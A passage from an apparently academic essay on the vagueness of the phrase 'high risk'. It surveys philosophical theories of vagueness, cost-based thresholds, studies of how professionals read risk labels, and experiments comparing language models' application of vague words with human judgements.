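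Permissible sharpenings must also respect connections between words. Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both. He calls such links penumbral connections. "High risk" has at least two. A lender's "medium risk" and "high risk" exclude each other, and if an applicant at 25% is high risk, so is an otherwise identical applicant at 26%.

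A points table with one cut-off always satisfies both rules, but a language model might not. If the model labels the 25% file "high risk" and the 26% file "medium risk", no permissible sharpening makes both labels correct. A researcher who had ruled out chance variation between runs could therefore show, without deciding where the boundary lies, that the model was misapplying the phrase.

On Fine's theory, "Some percentage is the lowest that counts as high risk" is true, because every sharpening of "high risk" sets a lowest percentage, but we cannot truly say of any particular percentage that it is the lowest. Graff objects that people expect a true claim of this kind to have a true instance, and that this expectation should carry as much weight in a theory of meaning as the intuitions Fine relies on.

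Fine defends his view by comparing vagueness to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing on a riverbank and has not visited a financial institution. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings of "bank", but neither "John went to the bank" nor "John did not go to the bank" is. An "or" sentence can therefore be true on every meaning when neither of its parts is. The comparison makes this result only somewhat less strange, because someone who says "bank" could tell us which kind they meant, whereas nobody who says "high risk" has a particular percentage in mind.

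Fine also accepts that it is itself vague which sharpenings are permissible. A lender's cut-off of 14%, just outside the range supposed above, might therefore be neither clearly within the meaning of the phrase nor clearly outside it. Fine later proposed a different approach, on which vagueness relates to a whole range of cases, not just a single one.

### Degrees of truth and the score

Degree theorists would say that "high risk" is partly true of a borderline applicant. In fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed, a sentence can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A classifier that outputs only a label rounds every applicant's value to 0 or 1. The classifier's score may seem to preserve the degree of truth that the label leaves out.

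An applicant's chance of default is different from the degree to which "high risk" is true of them. An applicant with a 41% chance of default is clearly high risk, so the phrase should be close to fully true of that person, even though they are more likely to repay than to default. We need a curve to convert the chance of default into a degree of truth. We can borrow the shape of Égré's curve for "tall", although his curve gives probabilities rather than the degrees of truth used in fuzzy logic. If we centre it on 25% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, "high risk" is about 0.16 true at 20%, 0.5 true at 25% and about 0.84 true at 30%. On these invented figures, the first lender's software starts printing "high risk" at 20%, where the phrase is only 0.16 true.

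A network trained on human assessors' verdicts would produce a different kind of score. If 60 of every 100 assessors would label a certain type of file "high risk", a well-calibrated network would output 0.6 for it. This is much closer to a degree of truth for the phrase. A degree theorist could say that such a score captures the human meaning by itself, while a score for default captures it only in combination with the curve. A loan officer would need to know which score she was looking at, since 0.6 would be alarming as a chance of default.

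Fine's blob causes trouble for degree theories. Suppose that "high risk" and "medium risk" are each 0.5 true of the applicant. "High risk and medium risk" ought to be false, because the two exclude each other. "High risk and high risk" ought to be 0.5 true, because it only repeats itself. Yet a rule that works from the degrees alone receives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases and must return the same answer. The three best-known rules all fail:

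| Rule for "and" | "High risk and medium risk" | "High risk and high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lower degree (Gödel) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiply the degrees (product) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Add the degrees and subtract 1, with a minimum of 0 (Łukasiewicz) | 0 | 0 |
| Answer the rule should give | 0 | 0.5 |

Cremers and Kalvelyte compared these rules with people's ratings of sentences about several items at once, such as "Students A and B are tall". Gödel's rule came closest to the ratings. For example, if a participant had rated one student tall to degree 0.8 and the other to degree 0.6, the rule predicted 0.6 for the sentence about both. This supports the rule when one vague word is applied to several people, but Fine's problem concerns two competing words applied to the same thing.

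Cremers and Kalvelyte also proved that, for the sentences they tested, Gödel's rule makes the same predictions as a version of epistemicism in which people assign probabilities to possible positions of the unknown boundary. In the example, both students are tall only if the boundary lies below the shorter one's height, which has a probability of 0.6, the same value that Gödel's rule gives. The two theories differ on Fine's case. If a single boundary separates medium from high risk, an applicant can't be on both sides of it, so the probability of "high risk and medium risk" is correctly 0. A degree theorist can therefore avoid the objection by treating degrees as probabilities, but the theory then becomes hard to tell apart from Williamson's, on which the applicant is either high risk or not and we are unsure which.

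### Boundaries that move with purpose

Graff's own theory makes the boundary depend on what people care about. She analyses "that car is expensive" as "that car costs significantly more than is typical". She builds on the linguist Christopher Kennedy's account, in which "tall" assigns each person an amount of height and an unpronounced element of the sentence compares that amount with a standard. Kennedy requires only that the amount meet the standard, whereas Graff requires it to be significantly greater than a norm. Whether a difference is significant depends on someone's interests. On this analysis, "high risk" means a risk significantly greater than some norm.

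The norm is not simply an average. If an accident killed all the tall basketball players, the tallest survivor would not become tall for a basketball player. Similarly, if a bank's safest customers all left for a rival, the average risk among those remaining would rise, but a 25% chance of default would not suddenly become normal for a borrower. Graff also argues that a comparison class has to be a genuine kind of thing. Her computer is the tallest object on her desk, yet it would be odd to call it tall for a thing on her desk. A training file can be almost as accidental a collection if it contains whoever happened to apply to one lender in certain years. An applicant who is riskier than nine-tenths of that file is not necessarily high risk in the loan officer's sense.

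Interests can move the boundary even when the comparison class stays the same. Graff describes a casting agent who needs someone to play the hairless Yul Brynner and tells an actor that he isn't bald. The next day she needs someone to play Mikhail Gorbachev and tells the same actor that he is bald. She means "bald for a man" both times. Similarly, the two lenders can agree about the applicant and about ordinary borrowers, but the excess risk matters more to the lender who would lose $4,000 than to the one who would lose $2,000. On Graff's theory, both can be right when the lender with more to lose calls the applicant high risk and the other disagrees.

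Her theory also allows speakers to draw sharp lines with vague words in some cases. Suppose a teacher splits her class by height into two basketball teams. Once she has done so, she can truly say that the tall children are in the A team, and she could have said so if she had split them at a slightly different point. But suppose two suspicious men in an airport are both a little over five feet eleven, and one is just noticeably shorter. A speaker describing them to a friend can call both of them tall or neither, but not only one.

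Graff's explanation is that distinguishing two very similar things takes effort. When we compare them and the effort outweighs the benefit, they count as the same for our purposes, so the boundary must fall between things we are not comparing. This also explains why the sorites argument seems convincing, since each step is true while we consider it.

A bank's cut-off resembles the teacher's split. While staff are dealing with two piles of applications, they can truly call one of them the high-risk pile. If an officer compares two applicants at 20.1% and 19.9% side by side, ordinary speakers would use the same word for both, but the software still separates them. On this theory, a fixed cut-off can express "high risk" until somebody compares a pair of cases on either side of it, which may well happen when rejected applicants appeal.

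The sorites argument is a problem for Graff's theory. If all forty-one applicants are on one screen, every neighbouring pair can be compared, which leaves no pair for the boundary to fall between. Graff answers that nobody can attend to so many pairs at once. She adds that drawing no line would be worse than drawing one somewhere, so the boundary falls where it is easiest to draw. This second answer is persuasive for a lender who must accept some applicants and refuse others, but less so for a bystander who is merely curious about who is high risk and loses nothing by leaving the question open.

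Stanley's *Context, interest relativity and the sorites* (2003) criticises both Graff's theory and contextualism, which holds that the content of a vague word changes as a speaker goes along the series. Raffman's *How to understand contextualism about vagueness* (2005) defends contextualism against Stanley. One difficulty for contextualism is a sentence such as "the first applicant is high risk, and so is the second", in which "so is" appears to carry over a single standard. Graff can avoid this difficulty because, in her theory, the phrase keeps expressing the same property while the applicants who have it change with people's interests. But her theory implies that an applicant could stop being high risk because the bank had found a cheaper debt collector, which many people would call a change in the bank and not in the applicant.

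### Deriving a cut-off from costs

Égré points out that even a two-category classifier needs a threshold, and that choosing one depends partly on utility, meaning how good or bad the results would be. The first lender's calculation is an instance of a general formula.

Let p be the probability of the outcome. A false alarm is a case that someone treats as high risk although the outcome would not have occurred, and a miss is a case that someone treats as safe in which it does occur. Correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the case as high risk then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and treating it as safe has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. The two are equal when p has the value

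p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Above the probability threshold p*, treating the case as high risk has the lower expected loss. For the first lender, a false alarm costs $1,000 and a miss costs $4,000. Only the ratio matters, so we can write them as 1 and 4. In an emergency department, suppose that sending home a patient who then dies is 99 times as bad as admitting one unnecessarily.

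| | Loan applicant | Emergency patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a miss | 4 | 99 |
| Cut-off p* | 1/5 = 20% | 1/100 = 1% |
| Probability in this case | 25% | 2% |
| Expected cost if treated as high risk | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Expected cost if treated as safe | 1.00 | 1.98 |

Both people are high risk by this rule, although the applicant is more than twelve times as likely to default as the patient is to die. A borrower with a 19% chance of default would not be high risk.

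The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the decision about one case doesn't affect another. A hospital with ten free beds and thirty patients above 1% would need a different rule. The formula also requires figures for how bad each kind of error is, and these are usually uncertain. If a default costs the lender between three and five times as much as a lost customer, the cut-off is between about 17% and 25%, which puts the applicant at 25% on the edge of the range. If a missed death is between 50 and 200 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the hospital's cut-off is between about 0.5% and 2%. The boundary is therefore uncertain even though the formula is exact. Graff would expect this, since she traces the vagueness of words to the vagueness of our interests.

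### A meaning or a rule for acting

Graff's theory is the best argument that the formula gives the meaning of "high risk". If a high risk is one that significantly exceeds a norm, and significance depends on what people stand to gain or lose, then the costs belong in the meaning. The theory would also explain why a nurse can naturally call a patient with a 2% chance of dying "high risk".

The formula contains no norm. Suppose that every patient on a ward has a 2% chance of dying. The formula classifies them all as high risk, but if the norm is what is typical for the ward, none of them exceeds it. People also separate the label from the decision in ordinary speech. A doctor can sensibly say, "She isn't high risk, but let's keep her in overnight to be safe." If "high risk" meant "above the formula's cut-off", the doctor would be contradicting herself, because the cut-off is the point above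 which keeping the patient in is worth it.

Legal theorists face a similar choice when a court applies a vague statute. The widely accepted view is that the court must first interpret the statute in a way that makes its meaning more precise. *Vagueness, interpretation, and the law* (2009) argues instead that the court only applies the law to the case before it and leaves the meaning intact. A bank's cut-off can likewise be understood as a decision about what to do with the applicant at 25% that leaves "high risk" as vague as before. But a bank that wanted only a rule for acting could print "decline" or "refer to a manager". "High risk" is a description, and the reader will interpret it by the ordinary standards for that phrase.

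The cost-based cut-off is therefore better understood as a rule for when to act. It could become the meaning of "high risk" within a group whose members all know the costs and use the term as shorthand for "worth acting on", as the staff of one emergency department might. A loan officer who has never seen the bank's figures does not belong to such a group.

### Probability and seriousness

So far the applicants have differed only in their probability of default, but people also call something a high risk because the result would be terrible. Vigorita (2003), in *Judicial Risk Assessment*, separates risk in the sense of probability from the "stakes", meaning how serious the event would be. A persistent shoplifter, for example, is very likely to offend again but will probably do little harm. Vigorita analysed 1,073 cases in which judges had explicitly recorded whether there was a risk that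 the defendant would commit another crime. Although that wording mentions only whether a crime will happen, his results suggested that the judges used some factors to predict reoffending and others to predict how serious it would be. If he is right, a tool that predicts only rearrest doesn't measure everything those judges meant by "risk".

Two speakers can agree about both dimensions and still apply the label differently. Suppose the applicant with a 25% chance of default would cost the bank $4,000 by defaulting, and a property developer with a 5% chance would cost it $200,000. Three loan officers accept these figures. The first goes by probability and calls only the applicant high risk. The second multiplies probability by loss, which gives $1,000 for the applicant and $10,000 for the developer, and calls only the developer high risk. The third does the same multiplication but considers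 $1,000 high as well, and so calls both high risk. The first and second officers disagree about how to combine the dimensions, while the second and third disagree about where "high" begins.

Égré describes the first kind of difference as a form of vagueness in its own right. The meaning of a word such as "intelligent" leaves open which qualities count and how much weight each should have. Multiplying likelihood by seriousness is only one way to assess risk. A small lender that would go bankrupt after a single loss of $200,000 has reason to give seriousness more weight than multiplication does.

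The second dimension also affects the sorites argument. *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics* (Dean and Sanders, 2025) shows that familiar versions of the argument assume a scale of measurement and a unit for the small steps, which someone has to choose. The one-percentage-point steps from 41% to 1% were such a choice. When probability and seriousness both vary, nobody can rank the applicants from riskiest to safest without first deciding how to combine the two.

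One of Fine's connections holds without that decision. If one applicant is at least as likely to default as another, and their default would cost at least as much, the first must be high risk if the second is. A classifier that scores only the probability of default never breaks this rule. But when one applicant is more likely to default and the other's default would cost more, as with the applicant and the developer, the classifier always ranks the one more likely to default as riskier, while competent speakers may disagree.

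When a cut-off is set by weighing the harms of different errors, a worse outcome lowers the probability at which the label applies, because missing it does more harm. The patient with a 2% chance of dying is "high risk" almost entirely because death is so serious. A relative who takes the phrase to mean that the patient will probably die has misunderstood it, even though the hospital has followed its rule correctly.

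## Surveys and vignette studies: what people mean by "high risk"

Someone who hears "high risk" has to guess how likely the bad outcome is. Researchers study these guesses by giving people a label and asking what probability it suggests, or by giving them a probability and asking for a label. The two methods produce very different figures for the same label.

### From a label to a number

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, surveyed 309 people who work in juvenile justice in the United States. About four in five were probation officers, and 15% were judges or magistrates. Each read a vignette (a short description of an invented case) about Michael, a 15-year-old facing his first charge, for simple assault. The versions differed only in Michael's race (Black or White) and risk level (low, moderate, high or very high). Participants estimated the chance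 that he would commit another crime in the following year. Later they gave estimates for a generic youth at each of the four levels, described only by that level.

The researchers excluded another 221 people who failed at least one question checking whether they had noticed Michael's race, age, gender and risk level. Of these, 123 failed the question about risk level, and failures were more common among people who had read "very high". The results therefore describe readers who noticed the label, and busy court staff may not always notice it.

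The table shows the mean estimates, with standard deviations in brackets to indicate how widely the answers varied.

| Label | Michael commits another crime | Generic youth commits another crime | Generic youth commits a violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.1% (11.7) | 18.1% (12.1) | 11.2% (11.1) |
| Moderate | 37.3% (17.6) | 37.3% (13.7) | 24.5% (15.1) |
| High | 51.3% (20.0) | 60.5% (18.9) | 43.3% (20.2) |
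| Very high | 54.9% (19.8) | 73.1% (19.9) | 56.5% (23.5) |

The averages rise with the label, but individual answers overlap a great deal. If the answers for the generic youth were normally distributed, about 11% of respondents gave "high" a lower figure than the average for "moderate". For Michael, estimates ranged from 0% to 50% after "low" and from 0% to 90% after "high", although a chart in the same article shows a maximum of 81% for "high".

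"Very high" added less than four percentage points to the estimate for Michael but more than twelve to the estimate for the generic youth. One likely reason is that each participant saw only one label for Michael but rated the generic youth at all four levels, and so could space those answers out. Participants also knew it was Michael's first arrest, which may have lowered their estimates at the top of the scale.

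If loan officers interpreted a bank's "high risk" label as these respondents interpreted a court's, they would take it to mean that the applicant with a 25% chance of default had about a 60% chance. On the same normal approximation, only 3% of them would take it to mean 25% or less. The comparison is rough because default and reoffending may have quite different base rates (how often the outcome occurs in the whole group).

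When Michael's risk was described as "high", respondents put the chance that he would violate his probation at 49.2%, slightly below the 51.3% they gave for another crime. The chance of a violation should have been higher, because a new crime often counts as a violation and so can a missed appointment. McPhee and colleagues suspect that respondents conflated the two outcomes.

A few people may also have misunderstood the comparison class. Thirty-three participants said their local tool reported a youth's percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools have no such data. McPhee and colleagues think some had mistaken a percentile for a probability. A youth at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of the comparison group, but if hardly anyone in that group reoffends, he probably won't either.

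In the second part of the vignette, Michael had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and participants rated how likely they were to revoke his probation and place him in a facility. The label had no significant direct effect on their answers. Their own estimates of reoffending weakly predicted their answers. An estimate ten points higher went with a likelihood of placement about two points higher. Few participants wanted to confine anyone for marijuana use, and the average likelihood of revoking probation was only 10.5%, which left little room for the label to have an effect.

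Differences in meaning explain only part of the variation in these estimates. Two probation officers could agree on what "high risk" means but disagree about how well the tool identifies high-risk youths, and the officer who trusted it more would give the higher number. To separate the meaning of the phrase from beliefs about the tool, a researcher has to give respondents the probability and ask them for the label.

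### From a number to a label

Gale, Hawley and Sivakumaran (2011), in *Classification of Risk in Psychiatry*, asked 252 psychiatrists, nurses, social workers and occupational therapists to imagine a computer program that could predict very accurately whether a patient would suffer or cause some bad outcome. The program had assigned twelve patients probabilities ranging from 0.0003% to 20%, and participants had to call each patient high, medium or low risk. A quarter of the participants judged the risk of a fatal assault on another person. The others judged the risk of serious self-harm, losing a job, or brief nausea from medication.

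Only 130 of the 252 professionals kept the labels in order. The rest gave a higher label to a lower probability at least once, which breaks one of Fine's penumbral connections. Among psychiatrists, 78% kept the order, compared with 35% of occupational therapists. A language model that makes this mistake has misapplied the phrase, but the mistake doesn't show that the model lacks the human meaning unless it also shows that nearly half of these professionals lack it.

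Gale and colleagues analysed only the 130 consistent respondents. The table shows the lowest probability that each of them called "high". An entry of "above 20%" means that the respondent did not call even the largest listed probability "high".

| Outcome | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal assault | 0.9% | 0.005% to 20% |
| Serious self-harm | 4% | 0.5% to above 20% |
| Losing a job | 4% | 0.1% to above 20% |
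| Brief nausea | 2% | 0.5% to above 20% |

For fatal assault, one professional's cut-off was 4,000 times another's. Everyone had the same probabilities and the same description of the outcome, so the difference was in how they applied the label.

The low median for fatal assault fits the idea that smaller probabilities count as high when the outcome is worse, but the other rows do not. Gale and colleagues found no significant difference between the cut-offs for serious self-harm and nausea, though the cut-off for self-harm would be much lower if people weighed costs as in the formula for a lender's cut-off. Seriousness seems to have affected the label only when someone might be killed.

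The typical cut-off of 4% for losing a job is also far from the 60% that court staff associated with "high". Part of the gap arises because the questions differed. One concerned the lowest risk that counts as high and the other a typical high risk, which is naturally higher, just as a man of 184 cm can count as tall even if "tall man" brings to mind someone of 190 cm. But that can hardly account for a fifteenfold difference. The list of probabilities probably mattered too. It stopped at 20%, and eight of its twelve values were 1% or less, so anyone who wanted to use all three labels had to call an improbable outcome "high" risk.

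### Scales, formats and comparisons

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, tested how the answer scale affects estimates of risk. They sent summaries of real psychiatric cases to members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 (28%) replied. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians whose scale distinguished more finely among small probabilities gave lower estimates, and instruction in how to make such judgements did not remove this effect.

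Clinicians also gave lower estimates when the scale used frequencies, such as 10 patients out of 100, than when it used probabilities, such as 10%. Yet at any given likelihood, they judged the patient to be a higher risk if they had answered in frequencies. Slovic and colleagues think that frequencies are more frightening because they lead people to imagine individual patients attacking someone. If loan officers react in the same way, an applicant "with a 25% chance of default" may seem safer than one "from a group in which 25 out of 100 default".

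The other cases people see can also change how they judge a risk. In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008), 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what terms such as "high risk" meant. When they described the risk of one group of violent offenders in words, comparison with a second group influenced their choice. This would be expected if "high" needs a comparison class and people take it from the cases they are shown.

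People outside these professions often have no settled standard. Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues (2017) interviewed 27 members of the public in Cambridge, England, for *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, and showed them their own estimated ten-year risks of particular cancers. Asked what would be a high risk for them, participants gave figures from 0.5% to 60%. The most common answer was 10%, given by seven people. More than half were unclear about why they had chosen their number, and one woman said it had just come into her head.

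Those who could explain their answers usually borrowed a standard from another context. One man argued that 1% was high because nobody would cross a road if one crossing in a hundred went wrong. Another used a threshold he remembered from heart disease. Many reacted more to the display than to the figure, and felt reassured because their result was near the bottom of the scale or in its green part. The sample was too small and too well educated (22 of the 27 had degrees) to show how common each standard is in the population. The answers do suggest that many people who can use the phrase "high risk" in conversation have never had to attach a number to it.

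### Whether to use labels at all

*The case against categorical risk estimates* argues that experts should stop describing risk in categories, partly because there is no consensus about which probabilities count as "high", and partly because sorting a continuous estimate into categories does not make it more predictive. It also argues that a category hides a value judgement about how bad each kind of error is. An expert witness who says "high risk" has made that judgement for the jury, although the expert's training gives no special authority to make it.

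The point about value judgements is weaker for banks, since they may decide for themselves which losses to accept. But a loan officer still can't tell from the label which losses the bank decided to accept.

Judges and practitioners nevertheless prefer categories, and the two most widely used forensic instruments, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, require them. This preference is sensible, because readers can't judge from a bare number how worried they should be. One of the Cambridge interviewees was relieved at his result but still asked whether it really was a low number. For *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026) interviewed 15 British clinicians about a tool that reports a patient's risk of suicide after self-harm as a percentage. Eleven preferred percentages to labels, which some criticised as misleading, but the clinicians too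 wanted clearer guidance on interpreting the figures.

Giving people a number also doesn't ensure that they adopt it. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, had 200 judges, lawyers, probation officers and other court staff read summaries of six real cases and estimate each offender's chance of rearrest within three years. Participants then saw the offender's risk score and the rearrest rate for people with that score, and estimated again. They changed 45% of their estimates, usually only slightly. In one drug case, the rearrest rate was 26%, close to our applicant's chance of default. The average estimate fell from 63.7% to 50.1%, still almost twice the rate they had been shown.

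They may have been reasonable. They had read about the offender's background, and Ruback and colleagues suggest they may have considered some cases exceptions to the general pattern. Whatever the reason, a person who knows the calculated probability may still have a different one in mind when deciding whether a risk is high.

Hilton and colleagues found that adding verbal labels to numerical probabilities made no difference to clinicians' hypothetical decisions. This counts against the claim that labels help, but it also suggests that they do little harm alongside a number. The study included only 60 clinicians, so it could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. The evidence against labels is strongest when readers see only the label, as loan officers often do.

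### Borderline cases in the laboratory

The surveys on risk mostly made people choose a label or a number, which leaves out cases where people would neither apply a word nor deny that it applies. Experiments with simpler words show such cases. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, discuss a study in which Bonini and colleagues asked some Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is "tall", and others for the greatest height that makes it false. The average answers in the first trial were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm. By these standards, people will neither call a man of 173 cm tall nor deny that he is.

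Bonini and colleagues attributed the gap to ignorance, much as an epistemicist would, and added that people who are unsure of a boundary would rather withhold a word than apply it wrongly. Alxatib and Pelletier think the results fit better with theories such as Fine's, on which "he is tall" is neither true nor false in the middle range. Both explanations predict a gap, so the heights alone can't settle the dispute. But they show that refusing to call an applicant "high risk" is different from calling the applicant "not high risk", so a questionnaire that treats the two as equivalent will misplace the borderline region.

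People will also agree that a vague predicate both does and doesn't apply to the same case. In *Contradictions at the borders* (Ripley 2011), 149 American students looked at seven pairs of shapes in which a circle moved step by step towards a square. Each student rated one sentence for every pair, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). One sentence was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square." Average agreement was highest for one of the middle pairs, at 4.1. This average understates how strongly individuals agreed, because they gave their highest ratings to different pairs. Most students gave at least one pair a 6 or 7, and the most common highest rating was 7. Only 14 gave every pair a 1.

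Several theories of vagueness have trouble explaining these ratings. Fine holds that such a sentence is false even in a borderline case, because it is false on every way of making "near" precise. Fuzzy logic usually allows it to be half true at most, which fits the average rating but not the many students who agreed fully. The students might have meant "near" in one sense and "not near" in another, so Ripley also tested "The circle both is and isn't near the square", in which the word occurs only once and is less likely to shift in meaning. The ratings again peaked at the middle distances. A language model that describes the 25% applicant as both high risk and not high risk may therefore be using the phrase much as people do.

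Égré explains judgements like these with a model in which a person has an imprecise impression of someone's height and compares it with a personal criterion for "tall". To judge whether someone is "clearly tall", the person moves the criterion. Égré also uses the model to derive how readily people accept "tall and not tall".

Similar application curves can come from imprecise impressions or from differing personal criteria, so interpreting a curve requires separating the two. Suppose ten loan officers each have an exact cut-off for "high risk", at 16%, 18%, 20% and so on up to 34%. None of them hesitates, but the share who call an applicant high risk still rises gradually from none to all, reaching half at 25%. Ten officers who all waver around 25% could produce much the same curve. A researcher has to ask the same people more than once to tell whether they disagree with each other or are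 each unsure. A classifier that labels the 25% applicant "high risk" in half of its runs would match both curves at that point, but it would behave like an individual officer only in the second group.

Even one person's boundary can depend on the order of the cases. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* reports two experiments in which people categorised coloured squares along a series from green to blue or from yellow to orange. People gave up the first colour word sooner than they would when starting from the other end. The researchers call this enhanced contrast, and it is the reverse of the effect they were looking for, persistence, in which people keep using the first word for longer.

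If the same happens with risk, an officer working down from the applicant at 41% might stop saying "high risk" at 28%, but when working up from 1% she might start saying it at 22%. She would then call the applicant at 25% high risk only on the way up. These percentages are invented, and an officer can read the risk as a number, unlike someone judging coloured squares. But the experiment makes it doubtful that people apply a vague word using a fixed boundary.

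People also seem not to follow the sorites argument in practice. Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, asked 40 native English speakers to pick out the objects that fitted a description, such as withered leaves, from a series that changed gradually. They stopped somewhere in the borderline region, though not all at the same place, rather than continuing far along the series because each object differed only slightly from the last. In a second experiment, verdicts on a borderline object varied with how much it resembled the clear cases shown with it. A loan officer who sees the 25% applicant among near-certain defaulters may therefore judge him differently from one who sees him among safe borrowers, even if both have been told the comparison class.

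### What survey answers leave open about reference

People in the same setting use different cut-offs for "high risk", and the distribution of cut-offs shifts with the outcome, the answer scale, the other cases shown and their order. A classifier therefore has no single human cut-off to match. One that uses a 20% cut-off could be typical of one group of people and extreme in another, so a fair comparison has to give people and the classifier the same cases in the same form.

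Even a close match under those conditions would be weak evidence about reference. Researchers who ask for the probability of "another crime" have already told respondents which outcome to consider, so the answers can't show which outcome a judge has in mind when she sees only "high risk" on a file. Ripley cautions more generally that people's responses don't directly reveal their competence with a word, because other things, such as inattention, also affect what they say. A nurse who calls a 1% risk "high" and a 2% risk "medium" has more likely made a mistake than given the words unusual meanings.

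People may also defer to others about what a label means. Suppose a probation officer says that a "high risk" youth has a 60% chance of reoffending, and then learns that the manual for her court's tool applies the label from 35% upwards. If she says she was wrong about what the label meant, she was already using it in the manual's sense and had a false belief about it, much as Luke did about Peano. If she says that 35% isn't high, despite the manual, she was using the phrase in its ordinary sense. She would have answered 60% on the survey either way. Records of how often labelled youths reoffend could show whether 60% was accurate, but not which sense she meant.

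## Experiments on language models with words such as "many", "young" and "slightly"

Researchers can give a language model the same cases they give people and repeat each case hundreds of times in fresh sessions, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. They can then compare the model's application curve with the human one. Much of this work uses everyday words, because it is easier to control the number of apples in a photograph than the riskiness of a borrower.

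### Comparing two curves

The basic design varies one quantity in small steps, keeps everything else the same and asks at each step whether the word applies. For "high risk", the cases could be loan files that differ only in the stated chance of default, from 1% to 41%. The share of "yes" answers often follows an S-shaped curve that two numbers describe:

share of "high risk" answers at x = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

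Here x is the chance of default in percentage points, x₀ is the midpoint, where half the answers apply the phrase, and k is the steepness. Suppose people's answers have a midpoint of 25 and a steepness of 0.3. About 18% of their answers are "high risk" at a 20% chance of default, and about 82% are at a 30% chance. A model with the same midpoint but a steepness of 3 has almost no borderline region, since its share of "high risk" answers rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over the same range. A model with the same steepness as people but a midpoint of 35 has a borderline region of the same width, centered 10 points too high. It would label the applicant with a 25% chance of default "high risk" only about 5% of the time.

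Many studies compare human and model ratings using a correlation, which can hide differences between them. If people rate how well a word applies on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model always gives half the human rating, the correlation is perfect even though the model never rates a case above 50.

### Early tests of "young", "warm" and "strong"

Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021), in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, tested LXMERT, a model that answered questions about photographs. They used yes-or-no questions containing "sunny", "cloudy", "young", "old", "new" or "adult" from two public collections, with ten human answers to each question. In one collection, they counted a case as borderline if any of the ten people disagreed with the others, which made about half the cases borderline. For "sunny", the model answered 99.7% of the clear cases and 69.8%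 of the borderline ones correctly. The clear cases therefore accounted for much of its good overall accuracy.

Accuracy is a doubtful measure for borderline cases because competent speakers disagree about the right answer, so the model's scores are more informative. People using a slider from "no" to "yes" put borderline skies somewhere in the middle and largely agreed about where. This suggests that individuals were hedging rather than applying sharp cut-offs in different places. The model's scores, by contrast, stayed close to 0 or 1. It assigned more than 98% of its probability to "yes" and "no", although its vocabulary included "partly cloudy".

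The design exaggerated the contrast somewhat. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ordered the pictures by their average human rating, so the human curve was bound to rise smoothly. The model had also learned from yes-or-no labels rather than slider positions. But a model trained on such labels can still give intermediate outputs, since it can learn to output 0.6 for the kind of picture that six people in ten call sunny.

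*Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) found more gradual curves with temperature words. Misra and Rayz gave the language model RoBERTa pairs of sentences, such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and "It is warm in the living room", and recorded the probability it assigned to the first implying the second. Across 13,410 pairs, the scores were noisy but mostly changed with temperature as expected. The scores for "hot" were roughly the square of those for "warm", which is how Zadeh's fuzzy logic represents "very warm".

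Some individual results were odd. For a living room at 70 degrees, with no unit given, the model scored "cool" at 0.93, "warm" at 0.90 and "hot" at 0.71, though few people would use all three words for one room. At 50 degrees Celsius, which is dangerously hot, it scored "cold" higher than "hot". When a sentence gave no unit, the scores resembled those for Fahrenheit, and Misra and Rayz suspected that the model had been trained mainly on American text. A model asked about "high risk" with no comparison class might likewise use the one most common in its training text.

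Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, worked in the other direction, from the word to its cut-off. They used a tug-of-war game in which players' strength averaged 50. Given the sentence "Jack is strong", people set a slider to the strength that Jack must exceed. The researchers also compared the probabilities that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 assigned to cut-offs of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The spread of people's answers gives an application curve, as the ten loan officers' exact cut-offs did.

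The model's cut-offs resembled people's for "strong", "very strong" and similar phrases. They matched for only half of the sentences that described Jack as "not weak" in some way. For "weak" and "not strong", the model's cut-offs were too high and showed no significant similarity to people's. A model could therefore use "high risk" much as people do and still misuse "low risk" or "not high risk".

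Even in the successful cases, the position of the model's cut-offs is better evidence of similarity to people than their spread is, because Lipkin and colleagues adjusted the spread of the model's probabilities to fit human answers. For each sentence, they used the setting that best fitted people's answers to the other sentences.

### "Many" and "few" in photographs

Later experiments used models that could follow written instructions, which let researchers question them in several ways. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 1,089 photographs showing between 2 and 100 objects of one kind, such as apples or birds. Each of 203 native English speakers saw 100 photographs, each with a sentence such as "There are many apples in the image", and used a slider to rate the sentence's accuracy. The sentences contained "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word.

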